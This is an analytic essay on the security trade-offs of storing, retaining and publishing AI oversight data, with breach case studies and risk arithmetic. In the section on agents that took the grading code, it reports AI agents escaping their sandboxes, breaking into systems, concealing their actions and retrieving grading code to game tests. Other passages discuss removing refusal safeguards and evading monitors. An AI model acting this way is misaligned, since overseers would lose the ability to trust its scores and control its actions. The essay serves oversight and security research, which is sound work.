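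Better defenses against distillation could make stealing logs more attractive. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. In OpenAI's own tests, according to O'Shei, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. If a rival that used to collect 150 million exchanges can now collect only 1.5 to 15 million, it would have much more missing data to replace with a stolen log.

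But collecting less data does not always mean learning less. The American agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Javaheri and colleagues tested one such method, which makes a teacher model's answers less useful for training. At settings that cut the teacher's own performance by 10% and 30%, the student model learned less at first but almost caught up after reinforcement learning.

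Hiding traces also makes oversight harder. O'Shei objects that customers need the traces to notice when an agent has stopped following instructions, and that without them the agent may do damage before anyone intervenes. If customers see only summaries, the developer may hold the only full record of the agent's reasoning, which would make its log more important to investigators and more attractive to thieves.

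### How long to keep logs

The simplest way to protect a log is to delete it. A service that records *n* conversations a day and keeps each for *T* days holds *n* × *T* conversations that a thief could copy. At 100 million conversations a day, cutting retention from 30 days to seven reduces that number from 3 billion to 700 million.

Investigators need time because misuse often becomes visible only as a pattern. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless until variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Javaheri and colleagues think existing defenses of this kind probably detect campaigns only in hindsight, so someone must still have the records.

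OpenAI's case shows how much the retention period matters. The company saw the first low-level activity on July 1, 2026 and fully disrupted the campaign on July 28. On that day, a 30-day log would still have contained the start of the campaign, but a seven-day log would have gone back only to July 21. Other investigations take longer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted over about nine months. Anthropic also searched 481 million transcripts for tests that had reached real systems, which it could not have done if it had deleted the transcripts.

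Developers keep different records for different periods. Under policies from 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic generally removed a consumer's chat from their systems within 30 days after the user deleted it. Anthropic began keeping chats for up to five years if users let it train on them. It kept chats for up to two years if they were flagged for breaking its rules, and kept their classifier scores for up to seven. Google deleted chats with its Gemini app after 18 months by default. If human reviewers had read a chat, Google kept it for up to three years, separated from the user's account.

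Keeping flagged chats for longer is a reasonable compromise, but it leaves a smaller archive with a much higher share of dangerous material, which makes that material easier for a thief to find. It also misses campaigns like the data-analyst one, in which no single prompt deserves a flag. A developer could instead delete the text early and keep only account details, times and a rough description of each request. That would preserve some evidence of coordination, though not what the model said.

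Outside evaluators often want no log at all. A developer that stored their test questions could train on them, and a thief could steal them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI forbids companies that sign it to store or analyse evaluators' test runs without express permission. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers on safety, compared their terms in the period of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5:

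| Developer | Terms for outside evaluators |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Access with zero data retention |
| OpenAI | Zero retention on request before release, if technically feasible |
| Google DeepMind | No logging, though evaluators may agree to share prompts and answers |
| xAI and Z.ai | No logging |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | No terms mentioned |

Several of these entries are based on the companies' own survey answers. Zero retention removes one copy of the most sensitive transcripts but leaves the evaluator responsible for the rest. If a test goes wrong and the evaluator has lost its records, the developer cannot reconstruct what happened.

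Courts can also override a promise to delete data. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments. It kept the material in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. The order did not affect business customers with zero retention, because OpenAI had no records of theirs to preserve. The duty to keep new chats ended that September, but in November the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million chats with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

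The plaintiffs wanted evidence of copyright infringement rather than safety information, but the effect on security was the same as if a regulator had demanded a longer archive. For about four months, OpenAI accumulated chats that it would otherwise have deleted, leaving more for a thief to steal. Removing names from the 20 million chats reduced the danger to users but did not eliminate it, since people often identify themselves in what they write.

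### Publishing interpretability findings

Interpretability researchers record a model's internal activity, look for patterns that correspond to concepts or behaviours, and test a pattern by strengthening or suppressing it. If suppressing a pattern changes the behaviour, the pattern probably helps to cause it. Someone else who obtains the test results also learns how to make that change.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) gives a clear early example. It studied 13 chat models whose weights anyone can download and found in each a single pattern of activity that largely controlled refusals. Removing the pattern stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

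More recent findings can also be used to make models either safer or less safe. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) identified patterns for traits such as malice and flattery in two small open models. Strengthening the malice pattern made a model talk like a villain, but the researchers could also use the patterns to spot bad training data and to keep a model from acquiring the trait. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu and colleagues, 2026) identified a pattern that tracks how far a model has drifted from its usual helpful character. Keeping models within the normal range of this pattern cut harmful answers to a set of role-play jailbreaks by roughly half, while pushing models away from that character made them more willing to adopt others.

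The debate about whether to publish such work began before these results. In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, supported interpretability research but warned that success could make it dangerous. People who understood how models work could build more capable ones, so he thought researchers should be ready to keep their findings private. In one modest example from 2022, the designers of the H3 language model architecture had already used test tasks based on interpretability research to work out what their design lacked.

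In *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan recommended deciding case by case. They favored publishing a finding widely if it would do little to improve capabilities, and showing riskier findings to a few trusted people first. Their approach resembles the tiers that the Canadian institute recommends for evaluation results, but they were mainly worried about faster progress, not attackers.

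The case for openness is that interpretability is still immature and needs more researchers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the field is in a race with the growing power of models. He urged other companies and academics to work on it, and wanted developers to disclose how they use it to test models before release. If the methods are secret, outsiders can't contribute to the research or assess those disclosures well.

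Some evidence suggests that the methods help overseers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The successful teams also searched the training data, so the exercise does not isolate the value of interpretability, but it shows how much an auditor can gain from access to more than the model's answers.

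Access to the weights also determines how dangerous most findings are. Suppressing an internal pattern requires control over the model's internal activity, which anyone running the model on their own computers has. A customer who sends prompts to Claude lacks that control and would find it hard to use even a precise description of how Claude represents refusal, though Anthropic could use it to make refusals more robust. If the model is open-weight, outside researchers can use such a description to repair it, and others can use it to remove the safeguards.

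Even for someone with the weights, a finding adds to the harm only if other methods would be slower or worse, and often they are not. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues spent less than $200 retraining Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat model to remove its safety training, and they didn't need to know where refusals came from. A state able to steal a frontier model's weights could presumably afford the equivalent. The usefulness premise therefore holds for findings about refusals, but they contribute little to *H*. A finding that shows how to make a model more capable could contribute more, because a rival could apply it to its own model without stealing any weights.

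The holder of the weights can also change. A developer may publish a finding while its model is closed, then lose the weights to theft or release them itself two years later. It could then restrict access to an internal report, but not to a paper it had already published.

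## Whether one central store is riskier than many copies

The exposure premise is that gathering oversight data in one place raises the expected loss. Whether that is true depends on how hard each store is to break into, how much worse it is to lose all the data than part of it, and whether several stores can fail at once.

### Four stores or one

Suppose four evaluators each keep records on a different AI developer, and each store has a 5% chance of a breach in any year. Losing up to three stores does 1 unit of harm per store. Losing all four does 20 units in total, since the thief can then pick the developer with the weakest safeguards.

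If each of the four stores has a 5% chance of being breached in a given year, the breaches are independent, and each causes 1 unit of harm, the expected loss is about 4 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.20 units a year. The chance that all four are breached in the same year is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000, so even if that caused 20 units of harm, it would add almost nothing to the expected loss.

Now the evaluators move everything into one central store and delete their own copies. Every breach does the full 20 units of harm. With a 2% chance of a breach, the expected loss is 0.02 × 20 = 0.40. This is twice as much as before, even though the central store is harder to break into than any of the four it replaced. The two arrangements have the same expected loss when the central store's chance of a breach is about 1%.

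That threshold depends on the added value premise. Losing the complete set does five times as much harm as losing all four parts separately (20 against 4), so centralising reduces expected harm only if the central store is less than one-fifth as likely to be lost as each separate store. If the complete set also did only 4 units of harm, centralising would reduce expected harm at any chance of loss below 5%. Anyone who doubts that the aggregate reveals something new therefore has little reason to fear a central archive.

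The result also depends on breaches of the stores being independent of one another. If all four evaluators use the same login software, a single flaw could open every store. A 1% yearly chance of that adds 0.01 × 20 = 0.20 to the expected loss, bringing the total for the scattered arrangement to about 0.40, the same as for the central store.

In practice, a new archive often adds a copy without replacing any. If the evaluators keep their records and a regulator also holds a central copy, the expected loss is about 0.60, and better security at the regulator cannot bring it below the original 0.20. It would be worse still if the four evaluators exchanged records until each held the complete set. The chance that at least one of them is breached in a given year would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, and any one breach would expose all the records.

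| Arrangement | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| Four stores with different records, failing independently | 0.20 |
| The same four stores, with a 1% chance of losing all at once | 0.40 |
| One central store with a 2% chance of a breach | 0.40 |
| One central store with a 1% chance of a breach | 0.20 |
| Four separate stores and a central copy with a 2% chance | 0.60 |
| Four stores that each hold everything | 3.7 |

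Splitting oversight data across several stores reduces a developer's risk only if the stores hold different records and do not fail together. Moving the data into one store, on the other hand, reduces risk only if the new store is much better protected and the developer deletes the old copies.

Real attackers choose their targets, which complicates these figures. A store worth 20 units attracts attackers who would ignore one worth 1, so moving records to one place may raise the chance of a breach. But four small organisations that pool their security budgets can afford protection that none of them could afford alone. Nobody knows how large either effect is for oversight data.

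A patient thief can also collect the stores one by one. Over ten years, each separate store has a 40% chance of at least one breach. The chance that all four are breached in that time is about 2.6%, roughly 4,000 times the chance that all four are breached in a single year. This matters only if the same adversary ends up with all the stolen records, and if those from the first year are still useful in the tenth, as instructions for making a pathogen probably would be and a jailbreak probably would not.

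### Break-ins at two American regulators

From June 2007 to July 2023, American chemical plants that held dangerous substances had to describe their own weaknesses to the government through the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, an online system that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later ran. It contained surveys of which chemicals each plant had and how it stored them, assessments of the plant's vulnerabilities, and its security plans. It also held personal details of people who worked at or visited the plants, which the government had checked against a terrorist watchlist.

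In January 2024 an intruder attacked this system. CISA (2024) told the plants in a letter that the intruder had installed a webshell, a small program for running commands remotely, on an Ivanti remote-access device and used it several times over two days. Investigators found no sign that the intruder had got past the device or copied any records. The records were encrypted, and the intruder did not have access to the keys. CISA warned the plants anyway because it could not rule out that someone had seen the data.

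The breached CISA system held oversight data, but nobody has shown that the intruder read the data, let alone used it. The breach is some evidence in favour of centralising, since a single archive can be strongly encrypted throughout. It also shows that expertise does not prevent break-ins, since CISA advises other American organisations on how to avoid them.

The incident also involved a shared weakness. CISA took two systems offline after the attack, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*. Vumetric's *Chemical facilities warned of possible data theft in CISA CSAT breach* (2024), citing The Record's sources, identifies the system other than CSAT as the Infrastructure Protection Gateway. Keeping records in two systems protects them little if intruders can reach both through a flaw in the same product.

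The programme that required the assessments had already expired in July 2023, according to CPO Magazine's *CISA Warns Chemical Facilities of Data Theft After Hacker Breached CSAT*, so for six months the government had been storing up to 16 years of records that it could not use for inspections under that programme.

At the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, an intruder stayed much longer and certainly reached oversight data. In February 2025 Microsoft noticed odd activity between an administrative account and the mailboxes of OCC staff. The intruder controlled a service account, a type normally used by software, that had administrator powers. The OCC (2025) told Congress that April that the emails the intruder reached included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition that it used in its examinations. The agency's acting head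 blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies".

Tech Monitor, citing Bloomberg, reported that the intruder had read more than 150,000 emails since June 2023. The law firm WBK gives a similar number, from more than 100 accounts, but says the access began in May 2024. The intruder therefore had access for between nine and twenty months.

The known breach at the OCC was in ordinary email, though the agency also ordered a review of the dedicated systems through which banks submit supervisory files. Years of messages and attachments had turned the mailboxes into an unplanned archive of bank supervision. A plan to keep oversight data in separate stores can fail in the same way if staff email the contents to each other.

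In a letter to bank chief executives a week after notifying Congress, the OCC (2025) wrote that it was still checking whether any of the information had appeared on the dark web. The letter did not describe any use of the information against a bank. The clearest consequence was for supervision, as JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon reportedly cut back what they shared electronically with the OCC because they feared for their own networks, according to BeyondMachines. The formula *p* × *H* leaves out this damage, since *H* covers only what the adversary can do with the records.

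### The theft of unfixed flaws from Mozilla

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tracks software faults in a database called Bugzilla. Most entries are public, but only privileged users can open the ones that describe dangerous security flaws. Mozilla's *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015) explains that an attacker got into one such user's account. The user had apparently used the same password on another website, where a breach exposed it. The first confirmed access was in September 2014, with some signs of access a year earlier. Mozilla announced the theft in September 2015.

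Bugzilla's logs showed exactly which of the non-public entries the attacker had opened:

| Type of entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Restricted for reasons other than software security | 110 |
| Minor security flaws | 22 |
| Severe flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in the released browser | 43 |
| Severe flaws that it had not yet fixed | 10 |

Only the last ten flaws gave the attacker a realistic way to harm Firefox users. Mozilla fixed two of them within a week of the attacker reading about them and five more within 36 days, but the other three stayed open for 131, 157 and 335 days. If the days each flaw stayed open after the attacker read about it are added together, those three account for at least three-quarters of the total.

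An attacker used one of the ten flaws to collect private data from Firefox users who visited a Russian news site. Mozilla believes the attacker learned about this flaw from Bugzilla. Of the four breaches in other fields, this is the only one with good evidence of harm to third parties. Even in this case, the connection to Bugzilla is unproven, since someone could have discovered the same flaw independently.

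According to a Mozilla engineer's account, *On the Right Fix, and Why the Bugzilla Breach Made Me Proud* (bholley, 2016), the attacker searched Bugzilla particularly for "confused deputy" flaws, in which untrusted code tricks a trusted part of the browser into misusing its powers. Mozilla had spent the year up to October 2014 making such flaws impossible in much of the browser, instead of repairing them one at a time. Most of the examples in the database would therefore have been useless to the attacker, as would similar flaws not yet reported. When Mozilla discovered the breach, only two of the severe flaws the attacker had read about were still unfixed in the released browser.

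The central store helped the thief because it was searchable. With one password, the thief could search for recorded flaws instead of having to find them in millions of lines of code. But the flaw that someone used against Firefox users would have been just as dangerous without the other 184 entries. The case supports the view that a store of individually dangerous records is a liability, but it is not evidence that records become dangerous in combination.

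After the theft, Mozilla required two-factor authentication, reduced the number of privileged users, and limited what each could access. The first two measures make a breach less likely, and the third limits the harm if one occurs.

### A nuclear list that anyone could download

The claim about combination had a better test on May 7, 2009, when the US Government Printing Office put a 266-page description of American civilian nuclear sites on its website. The government had prepared it for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The document included the building and vault numbers for highly enriched uranium stored at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, and a diagram of that part of the building.

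GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information* (2009) traces the mistake through several agencies. The Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had each labelled their contributions "Official Use Only". The Department of Commerce merged these with its own material in a central database, and only two diagrams in the merged document kept that label. The rest had only the IAEA's label, "Highly Confidential Safeguards Sensitive", which has no legal force in the United States. The agencies reviewed the draft several times without adding a label because they assumed that nobody would publish it.

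A confused clerk at the House of Representatives locked the document in a safe while she asked four other offices whether it could go to the printers, and she concluded that it could. Printing Office staff checked the scanned pages for format and page numbers. The compilation had less protection than its parts because merging the records had removed the one warning that everybody in the American government might have understood.

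Officials from the three agencies that had supplied the information told GAO that the release did not appear to have damaged national security. The agencies had screened their contributions beforehand, and most of the information was already public. Yet officials from all the agencies that had compiled the document thought that consolidating the information had made it sensitive.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which had found the document and posted its own copy, thought these positions contradicted each other. FAS's *GAO* reports that people around the world downloaded tens of thousands of copies and that the Department of Energy did not increase security at any site as a result. FAS argues that a document whose disclosure does no harm is not sensitive in any meaningful sense.

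That goes slightly too far, because a risk can be real without leading to an attack within seven months. The lack of extra security is stronger evidence. If officials had believed the list would help a thief or saboteur, they would have had good reason to strengthen security at one or more sites, but they didn't do so at any. The reasons they later gave FAS for wanting the list offline also had little to do with attackers. One official thought figures on uranium enrichment might put American companies at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. Another worried that other countries would tell the IAEA less once they saw how cursory the American declaration was.

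| Case | What outsiders reached | Way in | Known later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants, 2024 | A device in front of the archive, with no sign that they copied records | A flaw in a remote-access product | None |
| Bank supervisors, disclosed 2025 | About 150,000 emails, some with sensitive data on banks | An administrative service account | None |
| Mozilla, disclosed 2015 | 185 restricted entries, including ten severe unfixed flaws | A reused password | An attack on Firefox users through one flaw |
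| Nuclear sites, 2009 | The whole list | Publication by mistake | None |

These four cases cannot establish that scattered records are safer, because all of them involve a central system or a single document and there is nothing to compare them with. The record also leaves out breaches that nobody noticed, and thieves rarely announce that they have used stolen information. The cases do show that breaches usually happen for reasons that have little to do with the archive's design. Staff reuse passwords, software suppliers make mistakes, and labels get lost when someone merges two files.

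### METR's near-misses

METR's two incidents in 2026 show what internal divisions can achieve. In February, a month before the first incident, METR said that its protections included testing its security at least once a year and automatically escalating any alert left unresolved for 12 hours. These did not stop an attacker from using METR's stolen API key for three weeks, because the key was on a researcher's personal server. METR suspects that the attacker found the server by searching lists of newly registered websites for amateurish ones that mentioned AI agents.

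METR's staff failed to notice the extra usage partly because their own evaluations generate so much. They were also used to seeing strange error messages when testing unreleased models. The developer had given METR the usage for free, so there was no bill to alert them and no spending limit to stop the attacker.

The attacker got no oversight data because METR's access limits prevented the server's owner from reaching private models and confidential company information. These limits are a form of dispersal within one organisation, and they reduced the loss, as expected from the arithmetic.

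In May the separation failed, and some output from sensitive models ended up in a database meant for public ones. The attackers tried to trick staff into giving up their logins and used AI agents to look for weaknesses, probing the faulty query tool in passing. METR took the tool offline after learning of the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. The attackers did not try it again. To get the sensitive transcripts, they would have had to discover the bug, work out which records mattered and download them without triggering an error message. METR considers that highly unlikely, so although the bug exposed oversight data, probably no hostile outsider read it.

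The potential loss was larger than either incident suggests. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report, and to private information such as how the companies use those models themselves. METR has also tested the systems OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own agents. A thief with METR's full notes on both systems could learn which company's monitoring was easier to evade.

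### The October intrusion at Anthropic

Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, disclosed in October 2026 that its AI agents had reached Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. It was testing Anthropic's security under a company programme that lets outsiders look for flaws, although Anthropic accuses it of not fully following the rules. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral first spent days failing to break into the company's own software. Cathedral then turned to business software that Anthropic gets from another supplier.

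*AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), citing Cathedral's draft account, reports that the agents reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirms that they accessed a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but says they did not reach customers' conversations, Claude's responses, source code or model weights. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic has no evidence that anyone else exploited the flaws.

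Neither side has said that the agents reached oversight data. Anthropic's denial covers customer conversations, which make up most of a monitoring log, but press accounts of the denial do not mention evaluation results or internal risk assessments. Staff who discuss an unreleased model on Slack may well mention how it did in a test. Cathedral had access to such messages, so it may have seen evaluation findings. Messaging systems can accumulate a lot of information, as the OCC's mailboxes did.

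The *Washington Post* asked Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, to review Cathedral's report. Stamos thought the findings were significant, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). In his view, outside applications connected to a company's systems are a problem for everyone, but Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

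Other companies use the same software, and the supplier and the flaws are not public. If several developers and evaluators are among the supplier's customers, their stores are not independent, because the same flaw could expose more than one of them. Estimating the risk from scattered records fairly would require a list of the products the holders share. AI agents make shared flaws more dangerous because they let an attacker who has found one way in try it on every customer at once.

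### Agents that took the grading code

In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents escaped their restricted environments during internal cybersecurity tests, worked together and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also broke into OpenAI's systems and in some cases tried to conceal what they had done, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026). On July 19, five agents built on the work of others to run commands on the company's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026).

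Grading code is the software that decides whether a model has passed a test. It exists only to check models, so in this case an adversary clearly obtained oversight data. An agent that has read the code can aim to satisfy its checks instead of doing the task, and its score is then weak evidence of its abilities or honesty. Nobody has linked the grading code to harm outside OpenAI. The Hugging Face break-in harmed an outside company, but it began before July 19, so the retrieval of the grading code cannot have caused it.

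METR's August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face attack found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. A summary by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, lists other motives, such as finding solutions to particular tasks and obtaining credentials. The investigators worked almost entirely with data from July 7 to 13, and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure was outside their scope. OpenAI's account is therefore the only source for what happened with the grading code.

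In this case, how easily the agents could reach the records mattered more than how many stores held them. The agents were working inside the company's network, where they could reach the software that graded them. If an outside evaluator had kept the grading code and returned only scores, the agents would have had to break into a second organisation to get it. They had shown at Hugging Face that they could do that, but it would have taken another successful attack and given someone else a chance to notice.

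OpenAI's response to the incident combines separation and centralisation. OpenAI maintains in its technical report that safeguards it already uses in its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. The company plans to confine agents more tightly, monitor their reasoning and centralise its process for responding to incidents. Incident responders need to see records from many systems to recognise that 20 small anomalies are parts of one attack, so a company that divides its logs too finely may protect them from theft but fail to detect an attack.

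### More reports than repairs

Mozilla's attacker found ten severe flaws that were still open. AI systems now find so many flaws that a comparable collection could be hundreds of times larger. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reports that a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Only about 4% of these were marked as fixed, compared with 81% of the severe flaws that Mozilla's attacker read. The true share may be higher, because a maintainer can fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger.

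Reports of flaws in other companies' software are not strictly oversight data, though they are evidence of what the models can do. A public ledger can list a flaw without explaining how to exploit it. The danger is in the full reports, which Anthropic needed to tell the maintainers what to repair. No theft of those reports has come to light.

The backlog grows whenever flaws are found faster than they are fixed. If AI systems find 100 flaws a week and maintainers fix 20, the backlog grows by more than 4,000 in a year. Stronger security around the reports does not slow that growth, so the potential harm from a breach keeps rising even if the chance of one stays the same.

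Dispersal could work well here. Each maintainer needs only the reports on its own software, and a breach at one would reveal nothing about the others. Only the finder holds the whole collection. Once a maintainer had confirmed a report, Anthropic could delete the working attack and keep a short description, though this would make it harder to check later that the repair was sound.

### What a central archive would add

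A developer already holds nearly all the records about its own models, so a regulator's archive of them is an extra copy. The archive can lower the risk only if it lets evaluators or other agencies delete their copies. An archive that covers several companies also allows comparisons between them that no developer can make from its own records, as METR's files already do.

The contents matter at least as much as the location. In the calculation with four stores, theft of the complete set does 20 units of harm because a thief could use it to choose which developer to attack and how. If each developer kept the descriptions of its weaknesses until it had fixed them, and the archive received only scores and general findings, a breach of the archive might do 2 units of harm. At a 2% chance of a breach, the archive would then add 0.04 units of expected harm a year to the existing risk instead of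 0.40. Overseers would still learn that the weaknesses existed, but would have to go to the developer to see the descriptions.

Deleting old records would reduce the risk further. If the government had erased the chemical plants' assessments when the programme lapsed in July 2023, the intruder who broke in six months later could not have put them at risk. But if Congress had then revived the programme, every plant would have had to describe its weaknesses again.

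## What is lost when oversight findings are withheld

The net cost premise holds that withholding oversight data reduces *p* × *H*, the expected harm from an adversary, by more than *C*, the loss to oversight. *C* is harder to estimate than the reduction because it consists mostly of mistakes that outsiders would have found, and nobody can list those in advance.

### Swire's model of disclosure

Peter Swire, an American law professor, proposed a way to compare the two sides in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). Swire wanted to reconcile two pieces of conventional wisdom. Computer security experts often say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers learn that loose lips sink ships. In Swire's model both can be right, depending on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders:

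| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Little help to attackers | Public domain | Open source |
| Much help to attackers | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

Openness works best in the open-source cell and secrecy in the military cell. Publishing something in the public-domain cell, such as a street map, does little to help defenders or attackers. Information sharing is the hardest case because disclosure can help both considerably. If police forces circulate a suspect's description, more officers can recognise the suspect, but the suspect may also hear about it and change appearance. The holder of such information has to choose its recipients carefully.

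Swire argued that secrecy protects best against a first attack. It becomes less effective when attackers can try many times, learn from each attempt and share what they learn, though defenders can restore some of the protection by changing their defences between attacks. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of finding a hidden weakness, the probability that the weakness is still secret after 100 attempts is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

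Swire's model gives a developer more reason to hide how it trains its models than to hide how well its public safeguards work. Anyone can attack the safeguards of a chatbot on public sale hundreds of times a day, but a rival cannot probe a company's training methods from outside. Those methods may stay secret until an employee changes jobs or the rival makes the same discovery.

### Shevlane and Dafoe on AI research

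Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). Many AI researchers had taken their views on openness from computer security, where experts generally favor disclosing software flaws once the vendor has had time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that this norm would always suit AI research.

"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" considers whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, which corresponds to the unavailability premise, and whether they could understand and apply it, which corresponds to the usefulness premise. For defenders, it considers how many people would work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread to everyone who needs it.

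A vendor can usually patch a software flaw, and millions of computers then install the patch automatically. Misuse of AI often exploits people or institutions instead, which are much harder to protect. If a researcher publishes a better method for imitating voices, for example, a bank can stop identifying customers by phone, but nobody can reach everyone who might get a call from a fake relative. Publishing this kind of finding is therefore more likely to help attackers on balance than publishing a software flaw.

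This analysis fits some oversight findings well. Only the developer can repair a flaw in its model's safeguards, so an evaluator can tell the developer and keep the details from everyone else. But the remedy for some risks is a law or an industry standard, which many people have to agree on. Shevlane and Dafoe count slow adoption of a remedy as a reason for caution about publishing, yet laws are adopted in large part because of public evidence.

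Rival developers are also hard to place in either model because they are both attackers and defenders. A rival that reads how Anthropic monitors its agents could build a better monitor of its own. If the same document explains how the agents speed up research, the rival could also use it to build a more capable AI system.

### Cotra's case for open evidence

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that outsiders need far more evidence than they get. She thinks the study of how people might lose control of AI is at too early a stage for auditors to check companies against a standard. There is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and most of what companies claim about their safety is too vague to confirm or refute. Companies' safety claims have to improve before anyone can verify them, and that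 requires more evidence.

She therefore wants evaluators to practise "evidence transparency", which means publishing as much of the empirical evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but would not have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions.

Cotra expects three benefits. First, developers could learn from one another. To adopt a competitor's safety practice, a company needs enough detail to reproduce and test it on its own systems. Competitors face social and legal difficulties in sharing such details privately, so they mostly learn about each other's work from publications, which tend to leave out the practical parts.

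Second, scientists outside the companies could contribute, but they lack most of the relevant information today. A catastrophe would harm them as much as anyone, and they stand to gain much less from faster development than company employees do. Cotra thinks industry standards would balance safety and speed differently if people with these incentives helped write them.

Third, outsiders lose a way to judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can easily tell whether it investigated well. A company could then choose a friendly evaluator and get the same public credit as one that chose a strict evaluator.

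The first benefit conflicts most directly with the case for secrecy, because it depends on rivals learning details from each other. The third conflicts least, because a reader can learn a good deal about an evaluator's competence from its methods and part of its evidence, even without the most sensitive figures. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some intellectual property. METR published an appendix on its methods with its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but did not share its prompts or code. Cotra still thinks that someone who read the report carefully could interpret the incident about as well as she could.

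### The survey in the February risk report

In February 2026, Anthropic reported very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of its own staff about what the model could do. METR reviewed the argument using unpublished material and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Too few people had taken part, the answer options were too coarse, and METR knew from its own research that people answer such questions unreliably.

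Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. Suppose nine people in a survey say that a model could not do a colleague's job and a tenth leaves the question blank. If 28% of all staff think the model could, there is a 5% chance that nine randomly chosen people would all say no. Counting the blank as a tenth "no" lowers the share that gives the same 5% chance only slightly, to 26%. In an example like this, the small sample is a much more serious problem than the miscount, because even a unanimous result is compatible with a sizeable minority who disagree.

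METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the fact that no one had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field. It also expected Anthropic to revise the public text, and wrote a second review to cover the changes.

The error therefore did not lead to a wrong decision about Opus 4.6. But the same kind of survey could have misled people about a more capable model, and a reader who saw only a summary of the answers could hardly have noticed that an answer was missing. This is good evidence for giving evaluators private access, but weaker evidence for publishing the survey in full, since METR found the problems without full publication.

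The February report also shows how evidence can be left out without any visible redaction, so that readers may not notice anything is missing. According to METR's updated review, the report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on, but it relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

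### Two versions of the August report

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

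METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. That is only 1.5% below two, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

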